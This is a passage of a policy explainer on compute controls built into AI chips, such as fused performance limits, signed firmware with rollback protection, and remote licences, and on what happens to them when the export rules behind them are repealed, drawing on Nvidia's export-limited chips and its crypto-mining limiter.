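# What happens to compute controls built into AI chips when the rules behind them are repealed

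## What a control built into a chip is, and what repeal takes away

A hardware-level control on AI is a limit or check on computing carried out by a chip, its built-in software, or a remote service acting for the chip. Unlike an ordinary legal duty, which binds people and companies, it acts on the machine. Governments and chipmakers have begun to apply such controls to the processors that train and run large AI models. Some chips run slower so that their makers may export them, and some report their location. Researchers have also designed licences that a chip would need to keep working, though no government has imposed one.

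Most of these controls exist because of a rule, which a government can withdraw in a day. The chips already sold and in use, known as the installed base, keep the circuits, software and cryptographic keys they left the factory with. After repeal, some of these chips will still limit what their owners can do, others won't, and chips of a few designs would stop running.

### Why governments regulate AI through chips

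Developers build AI models out of data, algorithms and computing power (compute). Compute is harder to hide than data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and can cross borders unseen. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for regulating compute on four properties. Training at scale takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it. Sellers can withhold chips because they are physical goods. Regulators can measure computing power. Finally, very few companies make the chips, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points to TSMC in fabrication, Nvidia in design and ASML in manufacturing equipment. It also cites an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all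 chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them could leave most other chips unaffected.

The United States has controlled advanced chips mainly at the point of sale. Since October 2022, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026), American companies have typically needed an export licence, or government permission to ship, to sell advanced chips to China. The licence does nothing to the chip after it ships. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that export controls depend on being able to verify who uses a chip after the sale and to spot diversion through third countries, but provide no way to do either.

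One response is to build the policy into the chip. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, suggested delivering changes in export rules as software updates, backed by secure hardware. The same updates could deliver a repeal, if someone were still able and willing to send them. Congress is now close to requiring a measure in this direction. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (4 December 2026) reported that the Chip Security Act, a bill to stop the diversion of exported chips, had passed the last step needed for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which Congress has yet to pass.

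### Four places a limit can sit

A limit built into the silicon is the hardest kind of control to undo. The chipmaker leaves circuits out or permanently disables them at the factory, and nothing sent to the chip later can restore them. The best-known examples are the slowed-down chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

A limit can also sit in firmware, the low-level software stored on a device, which runs before and beneath the operating system. On a laptop, firmware displays the manufacturer's logo before Windows loads. The limit may be just a number in a file, such as a maximum speed, which a new version of the file can change. But the chip may require that version to be approved with a signing key, a secret number held by whoever controls the firmware. The chip checks the approval with a matching public key. Similarly, CNAS points out that on-chip mechanisms keep unauthorised applications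 off iPhones. Ansari describes Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, as having keys fused into it at manufacture and a start-up process that verifies signed firmware. Without breaking that security, the owner of an H100 with a firmware limit would need Nvidia's cooperation to remove it, even after the rule behind it was repealed.

The owner may also be unable to go back to the chip's earlier firmware. Rollback protection is a counter in the chip that only goes up and blocks firmware older than a set version. Suppose version 7 repairs a security hole and moves the counter to 7. Version 6 will no longer start, even though the maker signed it. This stops an attacker from reinstalling version 6 to use the old hole. But if version 7 also introduced a government's limit, removing that limit after repeal requires a version 8 without it, which the maker has to write and sign.

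The third place is a remote service, where a computer somewhere else makes the decision. Such services often rely on attestation, a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the software it is running. Google uses on-chip mechanisms to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. CNAS gives video games as another everyday case, since many multiplayer titles now use a security chip in the player's computer to keep cheats out. Operating licences also belong partly here, because somebody has to keep issuing them. Each licence is a signed message that lets a chip do a set amount of work before it needs another. A remote service can also exist without a law requiring it. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* reported that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia made location checks compulsory for foreign cloud firms that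 rent out its data-centre chips. Because this is company policy, a repeal in Washington would not end it.

Finally, the limit may be only a legal duty to report, to refuse a customer or to ask permission. Export licences work this way, as does the US rule of November 2026 against remote access to advanced chips through overseas data centres.

Statutes do not always specify which of the four they require. The committee text of the Chip Security Act, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), accepts a "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism", and periodic on-site audits count. The Commerce Department would choose among the options. Repeal would end the audits if the department had chosen those, but it would leave code running in every exported chip if the department had chosen a firmware mechanism.

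### How a rule ends

Repeal, in the broad sense, means any withdrawal of the governing rule. The kind of withdrawal matters to chipmakers and owners because some are more final than others.

Rescission is the formal withdrawal of a rule. Expiry happens on a date written into the rule, which gives everyone time to prepare, though legislators do not always set an exact date. The AI Overwatch Act, part of the same defence package, would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, without setting an end date. A court can strike down all or part of a rule and a higher court can restore it, so a manufacturer that removed a limit right after the first judgment might have to put it back after the second.

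The effect of non-enforcement is even less clear. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to extend chip-export restrictions to countries around the world, and moved to rescind it. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman's Townhall column against new chip controls, describes these as two separate steps. Until a rule is rescinded, its text still stands and a later government could resume enforcing it without writing a new one, so a cautious company would probably leave its limits in place.

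Replacement swaps one rule for another, sometimes after a gap. The notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* show that Executive Order 14141, issued in January 2025 on AI infrastructure, lasted about six months before another order revoked it. Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's main order on AI, was revoked in January 2025, and Executive Order 14409 brought back some similar tasks in 2026. The newer order expands voluntary oversight of advanced models but stops short of formal licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Compliance departments can adapt to such changes by revising their forms, but a chip with the rules built in would need new instructions each time, signed by someone authorized to do so.

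All five lift a duty. None of them, taken alone, obliges anybody to go and remove the thing the duty put into the chip.

### What repeal can leave an owner holding

A limit built into a chip's silicon normally remains after the rule behind it is repealed, as does a limit in firmware until the chip's maker signs a new version. If the limit existed only in the rule, repeal removes it.

Repeal can also cause a chip to stop working, depending on a decision its designers made years earlier. A control fails closed if the chip stops working when an expected approval does not arrive, and fails open if the chip keeps working without limits. If the control fails closed, a government that abolished its licensing office and did nothing else would shut down the chips it meant to free from restrictions.

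The remaining possibility is a chip that runs without restriction but keeps the dormant capability to be restricted. The licence-checking circuit and the public key are still in the chip, but nothing uses them. This is easy to mistake for full release, but whoever holds the signing key could turn the limit on again. Some proposals aim for this state from the start. CNAS argues that once a mandate has put security features into the most powerful chips, governments need not use them immediately, and that having them installed would allow a rapid response later. O'Gara and colleagues want researchers to create tools that governments and developers can choose whether to use as risks change. Both arguments concern the time before a rule takes effect, but a chip at that stage may be physically identical to one whose rules have been repealed.

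### An order that left no device behind

Executive Order 14110 is a much simpler case because its limits existed only in the text of the order. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing powerful models. Until Commerce set its own conditions, this covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Anyone with a large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and computing power. The order defined such a cluster as machines in one data centre, linked by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second.

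Companies, not the chips themselves, counted operations towards the 10²⁶ threshold and reported the results to the government. Ansari observes that neither the United States nor the EU nor the UK had set up an independent technical means of checking such figures.

Ansari mistakenly names Executive Order 14179 as the order that revoked Order 14110. Order 14148, signed on 20 January 2025, revoked it as item (ggg) in a list of 78 (Federal Register, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). President Trump confirmed this in a March 2025 White House letter to the Speaker of the House. The confusion is understandable because Order 14179 came three days later, dealt only with AI and announced in its first section that it revoked certain AI policies. But Order 14179 itself refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110" (Federal Register, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership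 in Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

Executive Order 14179 handled the slower part of the repeal. It told officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order and identify whatever conflicted with the new policy, which agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind as the law allowed. Where that would take time, they were to grant all available exemptions in the meantime. Even a duty that existed only on paper therefore needed some follow-up work after repeal, but nobody had to recall a chip, sign new firmware or keep a server running, and an official could grant an exemption by letter.

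Ten weeks after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, CNAS suggested that on-chip mechanisms could let developers credibly report training runs above the order's threshold. CNAS estimated that development would take at least 18 months and up to four years, but the order was revoked in less than 15 months. If the order had required a meter in the hardware, the revocation would probably have come after the meter was designed into the chip but before the first chip was finished, and no rule would have required its use.

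### How ready the proposed controls are

Ansari's April 2026 paper has the most systematic account of what engineers could build now. It sorts 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale adapted from technology readiness levels, which rate how close an invention is to working use from 1 to 9. The steps are "currently deployable" (levels 7 to 9), "near-term" (4 to 6), "requires R&D" (2 and 3), and "speculative" (1). Six mechanisms have an easy version and a hard version at different steps, so the summary has 26 entries.

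| Rating | Entries | What Ansari puts there |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 8 | Cloud providers' usage and billing records; classifying workloads; power monitoring; trade-data analysis; physical inspection; cutting off cloud customers; export controls; reporting above compute thresholds |
| Near-term | 7 | Workload classification that resists evasion; customer identity checks; location checks in software; a chip registry; attestation on today's commercial chips; outside limits on cluster size; controls on chipmaking supplies |
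| Requires R&D | 8 | Counting operations on the chip; attesting to AI workloads; proof of how a model was trained; a sealed "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip; attestation that withstands hostile states; off-switches; remote disablement; hardware-enforced licences |
| Speculative | 3 | Joint cryptographic approval of training runs; networking limits inside the chip; remote disablement that other countries would accept |

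The eight controls in the top row are legal duties, inspections and records that companies or customs offices hold. None depends on a limit inside the chip, and repealing them would be much like revoking order 14110. The controls that could outlast their rules are mostly in the third row. Ansari repeats an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would need four more years after development to spread widely enough. That brings the total to six to eight years at the upper end, longer than one presidential term. A mandate could easily lose its legal basis halfway through, when only some of the chips in use have the control.

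The ratings are Ansari's own reading of published work, without a panel of experts, and Ansari acknowledges that classified or proprietary work may be further along. They also go out of date quickly. Software location checks were rated "near-term" in April, and by the end of November Nvidia was requiring them of foreign cloud customers. The list has no separate entry for slowed-down export chips, the only kind of limit in silicon that companies have already sold in quantity.

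No government has yet adopted an operating-licence scheme for AI chips, so none has repealed one. There is also little experience with switching chips off remotely. Sharma (2026), in *'Kill switch'*, finds no widely documented case of Nvidia, AMD or Intel acknowledging that it had disabled deployed commercial chips over an export violation. Much of what can be said about repeal is therefore inferred from published designs, export-limited chips and older technologies whose mandates ended, though the designs do permit some definite predictions. In the architecture CNAS sketches, a security module blocks any chip that lacks a required, up-to-date licence. Because the module receives no information about why a licence is missing, it would block the chip whether the owner had broken the rules or the government had abolished them.

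## Performance limits fixed when the chip is made

Nvidia first slowed down chips for China in response to a US rule of October 2022. The rule restricted a processor only if it was both fast at arithmetic and fast at exchanging data with other chips. The arithmetic limit was a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on, and the data limit was 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, scored above 4,800 and had links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. In November 2022 Nvidia launched the A800, an A100 with the same arithmetic speed but links cut to 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it launched the H800, a version of the newer H100 with links cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second.

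Slower links matter most in large training runs, where thousands of chips constantly exchange partial results and a slow link leaves them idle. A company running a small model on one chip would hardly notice the difference.

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, dropped the test for links. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) doesn't name the A800 or H800, but it explains that chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. From November 2023 the bureau judged chips only by their arithmetic performance, using two formulas.

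### The two formulas

Total processing performance, or TPP, measures how much arithmetic a chip can do:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, that the chip could perform in theory. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is most of what a neural network does. The formula includes the 2 because chipmakers count each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed printed on the data sheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers multiplied. If a chip handles several sizes, its TPP is the highest result, excluding speeds that depend on skipping zeros in the data. A chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

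The other formula relates that score to the size of the chip:

Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

The die is the chip's piece of silicon. The area used to calculate density covers all logic dies made with modern, non-planar transistors, including any inactive parts. Without a density limit, a manufacturer could sell small, fast chips that each stayed under the TPP limit and let the buyer combine them.

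The 2023 rule sorted data-centre chips into two tiers:

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Exporters of upper-tier chips to China needed a licence, which the bureau would normally deny. They could ship lower-tier chips if they notified the bureau first and it raised no objection within 25 days. The 2023 rule required neither a licence nor notification for chips below both tiers.

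Nvidia's published speeds and die sizes give these scores for its chips:

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Links (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 400 |
| H800 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 400 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 |

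The H200's TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832, and 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives the same speed and TPP. The H20's TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, and 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9. The H20's speed also agrees with Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*, which puts the H100 at up to 6.69 times the H20's speed. The H100 and H200 are equally fast at this arithmetic.

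The 2023 rule therefore put both the A800 and the H800 in the upper tier, the A800 by only 4%. Nvidia designed the H20 to replace them, cutting computing speed but leaving the links at 900 gigabytes per second. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, which keep it out of the lower tier. It would enter that tier if its TPP reached 2,400 or its density reached 3.2. Nvidia cut memory bandwidth much less, to 4 terabytes per second compared with the H200's 4.8. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House panel on China, argued in 2025 that the H20's memory made it far better than any Chinese chip for inference, the running of models after training.

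### What the figures show about how Nvidia did it

The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, so its density is below 3.2 only if its die is larger than 740 square millimetres. At the H200's density, a chip with the same TPP would need only about 122 square millimetres, so Nvidia had to use roughly six times as much silicon to stay outside both tiers. The easiest way to do this would be to disable most of the arithmetic units on the H100's 814-square-millimetre die. The table is based on the assumption that Nvidia did this.

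Chipmakers routinely turn off parts of a die. A factory can blow tiny fuses to disconnect faulty sections, and Nvidia sells the H100 with 132 of its die's 144 processing blocks in use. A blown fuse is permanent, but a manufacturer could also leave the circuits intact and use firmware to keep them idle, and a firmware update might then enable them.

Nvidia's data sheets list the H20's speeds but not how Nvidia limited them. It is also unclear whether the links on the A800 and H800 are slow because some lanes are permanently disabled or because firmware sets a lower rate. When Nvidia launched the A800, it told reporters that the chip could not be programmed to exceed the government's limit. By that account, the chip's owner can't raise the speed, but Nvidia might still be able to because it holds the signing keys.

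The export rule also doesn't specify how a chip's speed must be limited. It calls for the chip's theoretical maximum speed, which it takes to be the highest speed the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. A chip with blown fuses and a chip with idle but working circuits would therefore get the same score. The difference hardly matters for export, but after a repeal it determines whether the lost speed can be restored. It is safer for an owner to assume that the H20's missing arithmetic speed can't be restored, because chipmakers often use fuses for this purpose and Nvidia has a strong reason to prevent hacked upgrades. This is an inference, and the evidence for the links is weaker still.

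### One chip through four changes of policy

California Insider's *Lawmakers Probe Trump Approval of Nvidia AI Chips Sales to China* describes the H20 as a degraded version of the H200. An H20 that a Chinese company bought early in 2025 would have kept running at 148 trillion operations per second after the Trump administration halted further sales in April, withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, and allowed sales again in July.

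The company could now buy more H20s, but few Chinese firms wanted to. Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025) reported that the H20 brought Nvidia only about $50 million in its third fiscal quarter, while Beijing was reportedly steering state bodies away from Nvidia's products.

A much larger loosening came on 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) linked its new January rule directly to that announcement. Under the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials would review licence applications for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second case by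 case, instead of presuming denial as before.

Nvidia reduced the performance of its chips to fit the limits in 2022 and 2023, but this time the government set the limits to fit chips already on the market. The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X, whose TPP of 20,800 is 1% below the limit, by Introl's figures. It also requires that Americans can already buy the product, so a Chinese buyer would get an ordinary H200 rather than a special slow version.

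None of this affected the 10,000 H20s. The January rule applies to new exports and has no provision for raising the speed of a chip already in China. An independent American laboratory must check samples of each shipment before it leaves the United States, which confirms what new buyers are getting but doesn't affect older chips abroad. Applicants must also explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch. Officials evidently expected that specifications could change under the same model name, but only from one shipment to the next.

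To gain from the new rule, the company had to buy H200s. Each does as much 16-bit arithmetic as 6.69 H20s, so 10,000 of them would match about 67,000 H20s. To buy them, it needed an American licence, Beijing's permission to import and a supplier willing to ship, and for most of 2026 it could not get all three at once.

The Commerce Department approved 879,000 H200s and MI325Xs for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee records described in *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. The companies had asked for 3.4 million. The approvals included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

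Deliveries were far smaller:

- On 24 February 2026 a Commerce Department official told the committee that Nvidia had not yet sold a single H200 to China, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported.
- In May The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* found that none had arrived, though about ten firms held licences for up to 75,000 each. Beijing had told its technology companies to wait.
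- In July another Commerce official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026).
- By November several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, and some 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

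On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping its licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reported that she gave no reason, and that these chips had earned $2.4 billion in China in the previous quarter, about 2% of Nvidia's revenue. The January rule remained in force. Companies that had already received H200s kept running them at full speed, while the rest had only the chips they already owned.

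Congress may soon make the performance threshold harder to change. A June 2026 text of the AI Overwatch Act (House Rules Committee, 2026) would restrict chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more and keep both formulas as they were worded on 1 January 2026. If it became law, the Commerce Department could no longer loosen the restriction by changing how exporters calculate the score.

### How quickly new chips outnumber the old

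If a performance limit built into a chip outlasts the rule behind it, its importance depends on how much of the world's computing power still comes from chips with that limit. The same calculation of that share works for any other control that stays in chips already sold. It starts from an October 2026 estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

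If sales always grow 2.5-fold a year and no chip is retired, the total ever sold also grows 2.5-fold a year. The number sold before repeal stays fixed, so its share of the total after *t* years is 1 ÷ 2.5*ᵗ*, or 40% after one year, 16% after two and 6.4% after three.

It falls so fast because recent sales make up most of the stock. At this rate of growth, all the chips ever sold equal only about 13 months of sales at the current pace. Past growth was not constant, and Epoch AI estimates it was roughly sixfold in 2023, but accounting for that lowers the one-year figure only from 40% to 39%.

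The other assumptions matter more. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the earlier history as it was:

| What happens after repeal | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales grow 2.5-fold a year, no chip retires | 40% | 16% | 6.4% |
| The same, but every chip retires at five years | 39% | 15% | 5.4% |
| Growth slows to 1.5-fold a year | 47% | 26% | 16% |
| Sales stop growing and hold steady | 52% | 35% | 27% |
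| Purchases drop to a quarter and hold steady | 81% | 69% | 59% |
| No new chips at all | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Retirement barely changes the result, because most of the chips in use on any given day are young. There is little direct data on how long AI chips last. The large cloud companies write off their servers over about five or six years, but that is an accounting estimate, not a record of machines failing. Better evidence comes from an Institute for Progress report, quoted by Asianet Newsable, which found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 still ran mainly on Hopper chips, a generation Nvidia introduced in 2022. Sales had already shifted to newer chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the H100, a Hopper chip, earned less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, while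 the newer B300 earned more than half.

Slower growth has a bigger effect. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown but can't yet rule out chance, and suggests it may be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, reaches customers. Even if sales stopped growing, the old chips' share would fall to about a quarter within three years.

The most important factor is who gets to buy the new chips, which the worldwide average doesn't show. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If the total grew 2.5-fold a year over that period, the five companies' holdings grew about 2.7-fold a year and everyone else's about 2.2-fold. At those rates, three years after a repeal, old chips would make up 5% of the five companies' computing power and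 10% of everyone else's.

The gap between countries is wider. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites Epoch AI data giving the United States about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. According to Asianet Newsable, Nvidia's revenue from China rose from $10.3 billion in 2023 to $17.1 billion in 2024, and was $11.3 billion in the first nine months of 2025, an annual rate of about $15 billion. These figures include products other than AI chips, and a dollar buys more computing power each year. Still, the table's row for steady sales describes Chinese owners of Nvidia chips better than its top row does. Since Nvidia's announcement in November 2026, the bottom row may be closer for its data-centre chips. The H20 could easily remain important in China long after equivalent chips in the United States had become a negligible share of computing power there.

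China also has other sources of chips. Chips from its own manufacturers carry no American limit, so each one reduces the slowed-down chips' share of the country's stock, though Tom's Hardware cited an expected output of only 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B processors for 2025. Smugglers also bring in full-speed chips. Gomes describes a network, broken up by the US Justice Department, that moved at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. That is about 1% of Nvidia's annual revenue from China, but the network probably accounted for only part of the smuggling.

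Resale changes where old chips are but not their share of the worldwide stock. Owners who can upgrade sell to those who can't, so the slowed-down chips should gather where access to new ones is most limited. American law restricts some of this trade. The January 2026 rule kept the presumption of denial for re-exports and for transfers within China, even of chips in the H200's class. A Chinese company with H800s, which have the same TPP as the H200, would therefore need an American licence to transfer them to another company in China and would probably not get one.

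The same arithmetic applies in reverse to a new mandate. If every chip sold after a certain date had to carry some control, 60% of the world's computing power would have it after one year and 97% after four. That fits the four-year rollout Ansari cites. A control that took four years to spread would take about as long to fade out if the only way to remove it were to wait.

These shares measure computing power. The share of devices sold before repeal would fall more slowly, because each generation of chips does more work per chip. If the computing power of the average new chip rose 1.5-fold a year, the number sold would need to grow only about 1.7-fold a year to produce the same 2.5-fold growth in total computing power. Chips sold before repeal would then still be 22% of all devices after three years, more than three times their share of computing power. The number of devices matters most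 for limits in firmware, because every older device needs an update.

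## Limits set by the maker's signed firmware

A firmware limit is easier to undo than a blown fuse because one new file can lift it. But a chip runs a new firmware file only if it passes two tests, and after a repeal only the chip's maker can produce a file that passes both.

### How a chip accepts firmware

The tests run every time the chip starts. Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* sets out the sequence for Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, the generations that include the H100 and the B300:

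1. A small security processor inside the chip starts as soon as the power comes on. It runs code from read-only memory, which nobody can change after manufacture.
2. The driver, the program through which the computer's operating system controls the chip, waits for the security processor to finish checking itself. The driver then sends it the location of a firmware file in the computer's memory, along with a hash, a public key and a signature.
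3. The security processor checks the signature and, if it is valid, starts that firmware.
4. That firmware checks and starts the main firmware, which manages the chip from then on.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing any part of the file changes the fingerprint. The signature scheme is RSA with 3,072-bit keys. The maker publishes two numbers, *n* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. It pads the hash to a standard length, treats the result as a number *h*, and computes the signature *s*:

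s = hᵈ mod n

"Mod n" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. The chip computes sᵉ mod n, which gives back *h* if the maker used the right *d*, and compares the result with the file's hash. An owner who edits a speed limit in the file changes *h* and can't compute a matching signature without *d*. Deriving *d* from the public numbers would mean factoring *n*, and nobody has factored a number anywhere near that long.

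The driver supplies the public key along with the file, so the chip also needs some way to confirm that the key is Nvidia's. Ansari describes keys fused into the H100 at manufacture, which would serve that purpose.

The other test uses the version counter for rollback protection. Petrie's design for adding operating licences to chips by firmware update relies on this counter (*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, 2024). Petrie quotes Nvidia's product brief for the H100, which lists rollback protection together with key revocation. Revocation lets a maker cancel one of its own signing keys, after which the chip rejects even genuine files that depend on that key.

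If version 7 brought in a government's speed limit and moved the counter to 7, as in the earlier example, the chip treats four possible files like this:

| Firmware file | Valid signature? | Version 7 or later? | Does it run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's version 6, without the limit | Yes | No | No |
| Owner's edit of version 7, without the limit | No | Yes | No |
| Maker's version 7, with the limit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
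| Maker's version 8, without the limit | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last file would free the chip, so repealing the rule leaves the decision to a company. A repeal could hardly abolish the two tests instead, because they also keep out malicious firmware and most owners would want them even without a mandate.

Someone has to raise the counter, and for new chips Petrie suggests doing this at the factory. For chips already sold, regulators would ask owners to raise it when they install the new firmware, and ideally check through attestation that they had. Chips of the same model could therefore be in different positions when the rule is repealed. An owner who never installed version 7 has no limit to remove, and one who installed it without raising the counter can return to version 6. An owner who installed it and raised the counter has to wait for the maker to release firmware without the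 limit.

The maker must also leave the limit out of later versions. If version 9 closes a security hole but restores the limit, owners will have to choose between speed and security. The maker can't rush version 8 either. Petrie warns that attackers can exploit a flaw in any signed release on chips whose counters still allow that release, and so recommends testing each one thoroughly. Petrie roughly estimated that writing the licensing firmware would take three months for a proof of concept and six for a sturdier version. Removing a limit should take less time than adding one, but the firmware would still need testing.

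A designer could make the limit easier to lift by storing it as a setting. Hopper and Blackwell chips already allow some settings to be changed without new firmware. The kernel documentation gives error correction and the configuration of NVLink, Nvidia's chip-to-chip links, as examples, but doesn't mention an export limit. The firmware would have to stop owners from changing a speed limit stored this way while the rule was in force, so somebody would still need the authority to unlock it afterwards.

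### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has added a limit of this general kind to its chips and later lifted it. The episode is evidence of how removal works in practice, but only weak evidence of what a company would do after a legal repeal, because no government had asked for the limit.

In early 2021 gamers were struggling to buy graphics cards, partly because people were using them to mine Ethereum, then the second most valuable cryptocurrency. Miners earned coins by making huge numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle, and a card's hash rate is the number of guesses it makes per second. On 18 February Nvidia announced that the RTX 3060, due on 25 February, would mine Ethereum at about half its full hash rate (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). The driver would slow the card when it detected signs of Ethereum's mining algorithm.

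Nvidia put its cryptocurrency mining limit in the driver and relied on the card's firmware to protect it. The company told PC Gamer, in *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*, that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the firmware prevented users from removing the limit. The chips were from Nvidia's Ampere generation, which already verified its firmware after every reset, according to *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* in the Linux kernel documentation.

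In May 2021 Nvidia extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Wuebbling promised in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that boxes and shop listings would carry the label "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR, and that cards people had already bought would keep their full speed. Nvidia also tightened the limit on the RTX 3060. Its notice for driver 466.27 made that version the minimum for cards shipped from mid-May. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (2021) explained that the new cards could not use a driver Nvidia had accidentally released without the full limit. The minimum version worked like a rollback counter, and Nvidia could apply it only to cards it had not yet shipped.

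Ethereum stopped using mining on 15 September 2022. On 12 October, Nvidia released Windows driver 522.25, and owners of limited cards found that they could mine at full speed. *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs* (Shilov, 2022) reported the same change in a Linux driver and listed the RTX 3070 Ti, 3080 Ti and 3090 Ti among the cards that benefited.

Nvidia's notices confirm when the hashrate limit began, that it cut hashrate by about 50%, and when driver 522.25 was released, but not that the limit was removed. Nvidia's article on the driver, *GeForce RTX 4090 Game Ready Driver* (Burnes, 2022), covers a new graphics card and faster games but doesn't mention the limit. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022), the release notes didn't mention it either, and news of the removal came from a Reddit user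 who had tested a card.

The best confirmation is a test reported in PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022). An RTX 3080 Ti mined Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency than Ethereum with a nearly identical algorithm, first on an older driver and then on driver 522.25. Its speed rose from 75 million to over 103 million hashes per second, or about 37%. A limit of one half would have held the card to about 52 million on the old driver, but miners had found ways around much of the limit by then, which may explain the higher speed.

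Owners only had to install an ordinary driver update to remove the limit. None of these reports describes a change to the firmware on the card, so the card's half of the handshake is probably still there, unused. An owner who never updated the driver still has the limit.

Conditions for removing the limit were unusually favourable. Nvidia was still writing drivers for these cards, and it lost nothing by lifting the limit because mining was no longer profitable. TechPowerUp suspected that Nvidia wanted to clear unsold stock. PC Gamer thought this made little sense with so few miners left to buy the cards, and believed Nvidia was tidying up surplus code.

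### The broadcast flag

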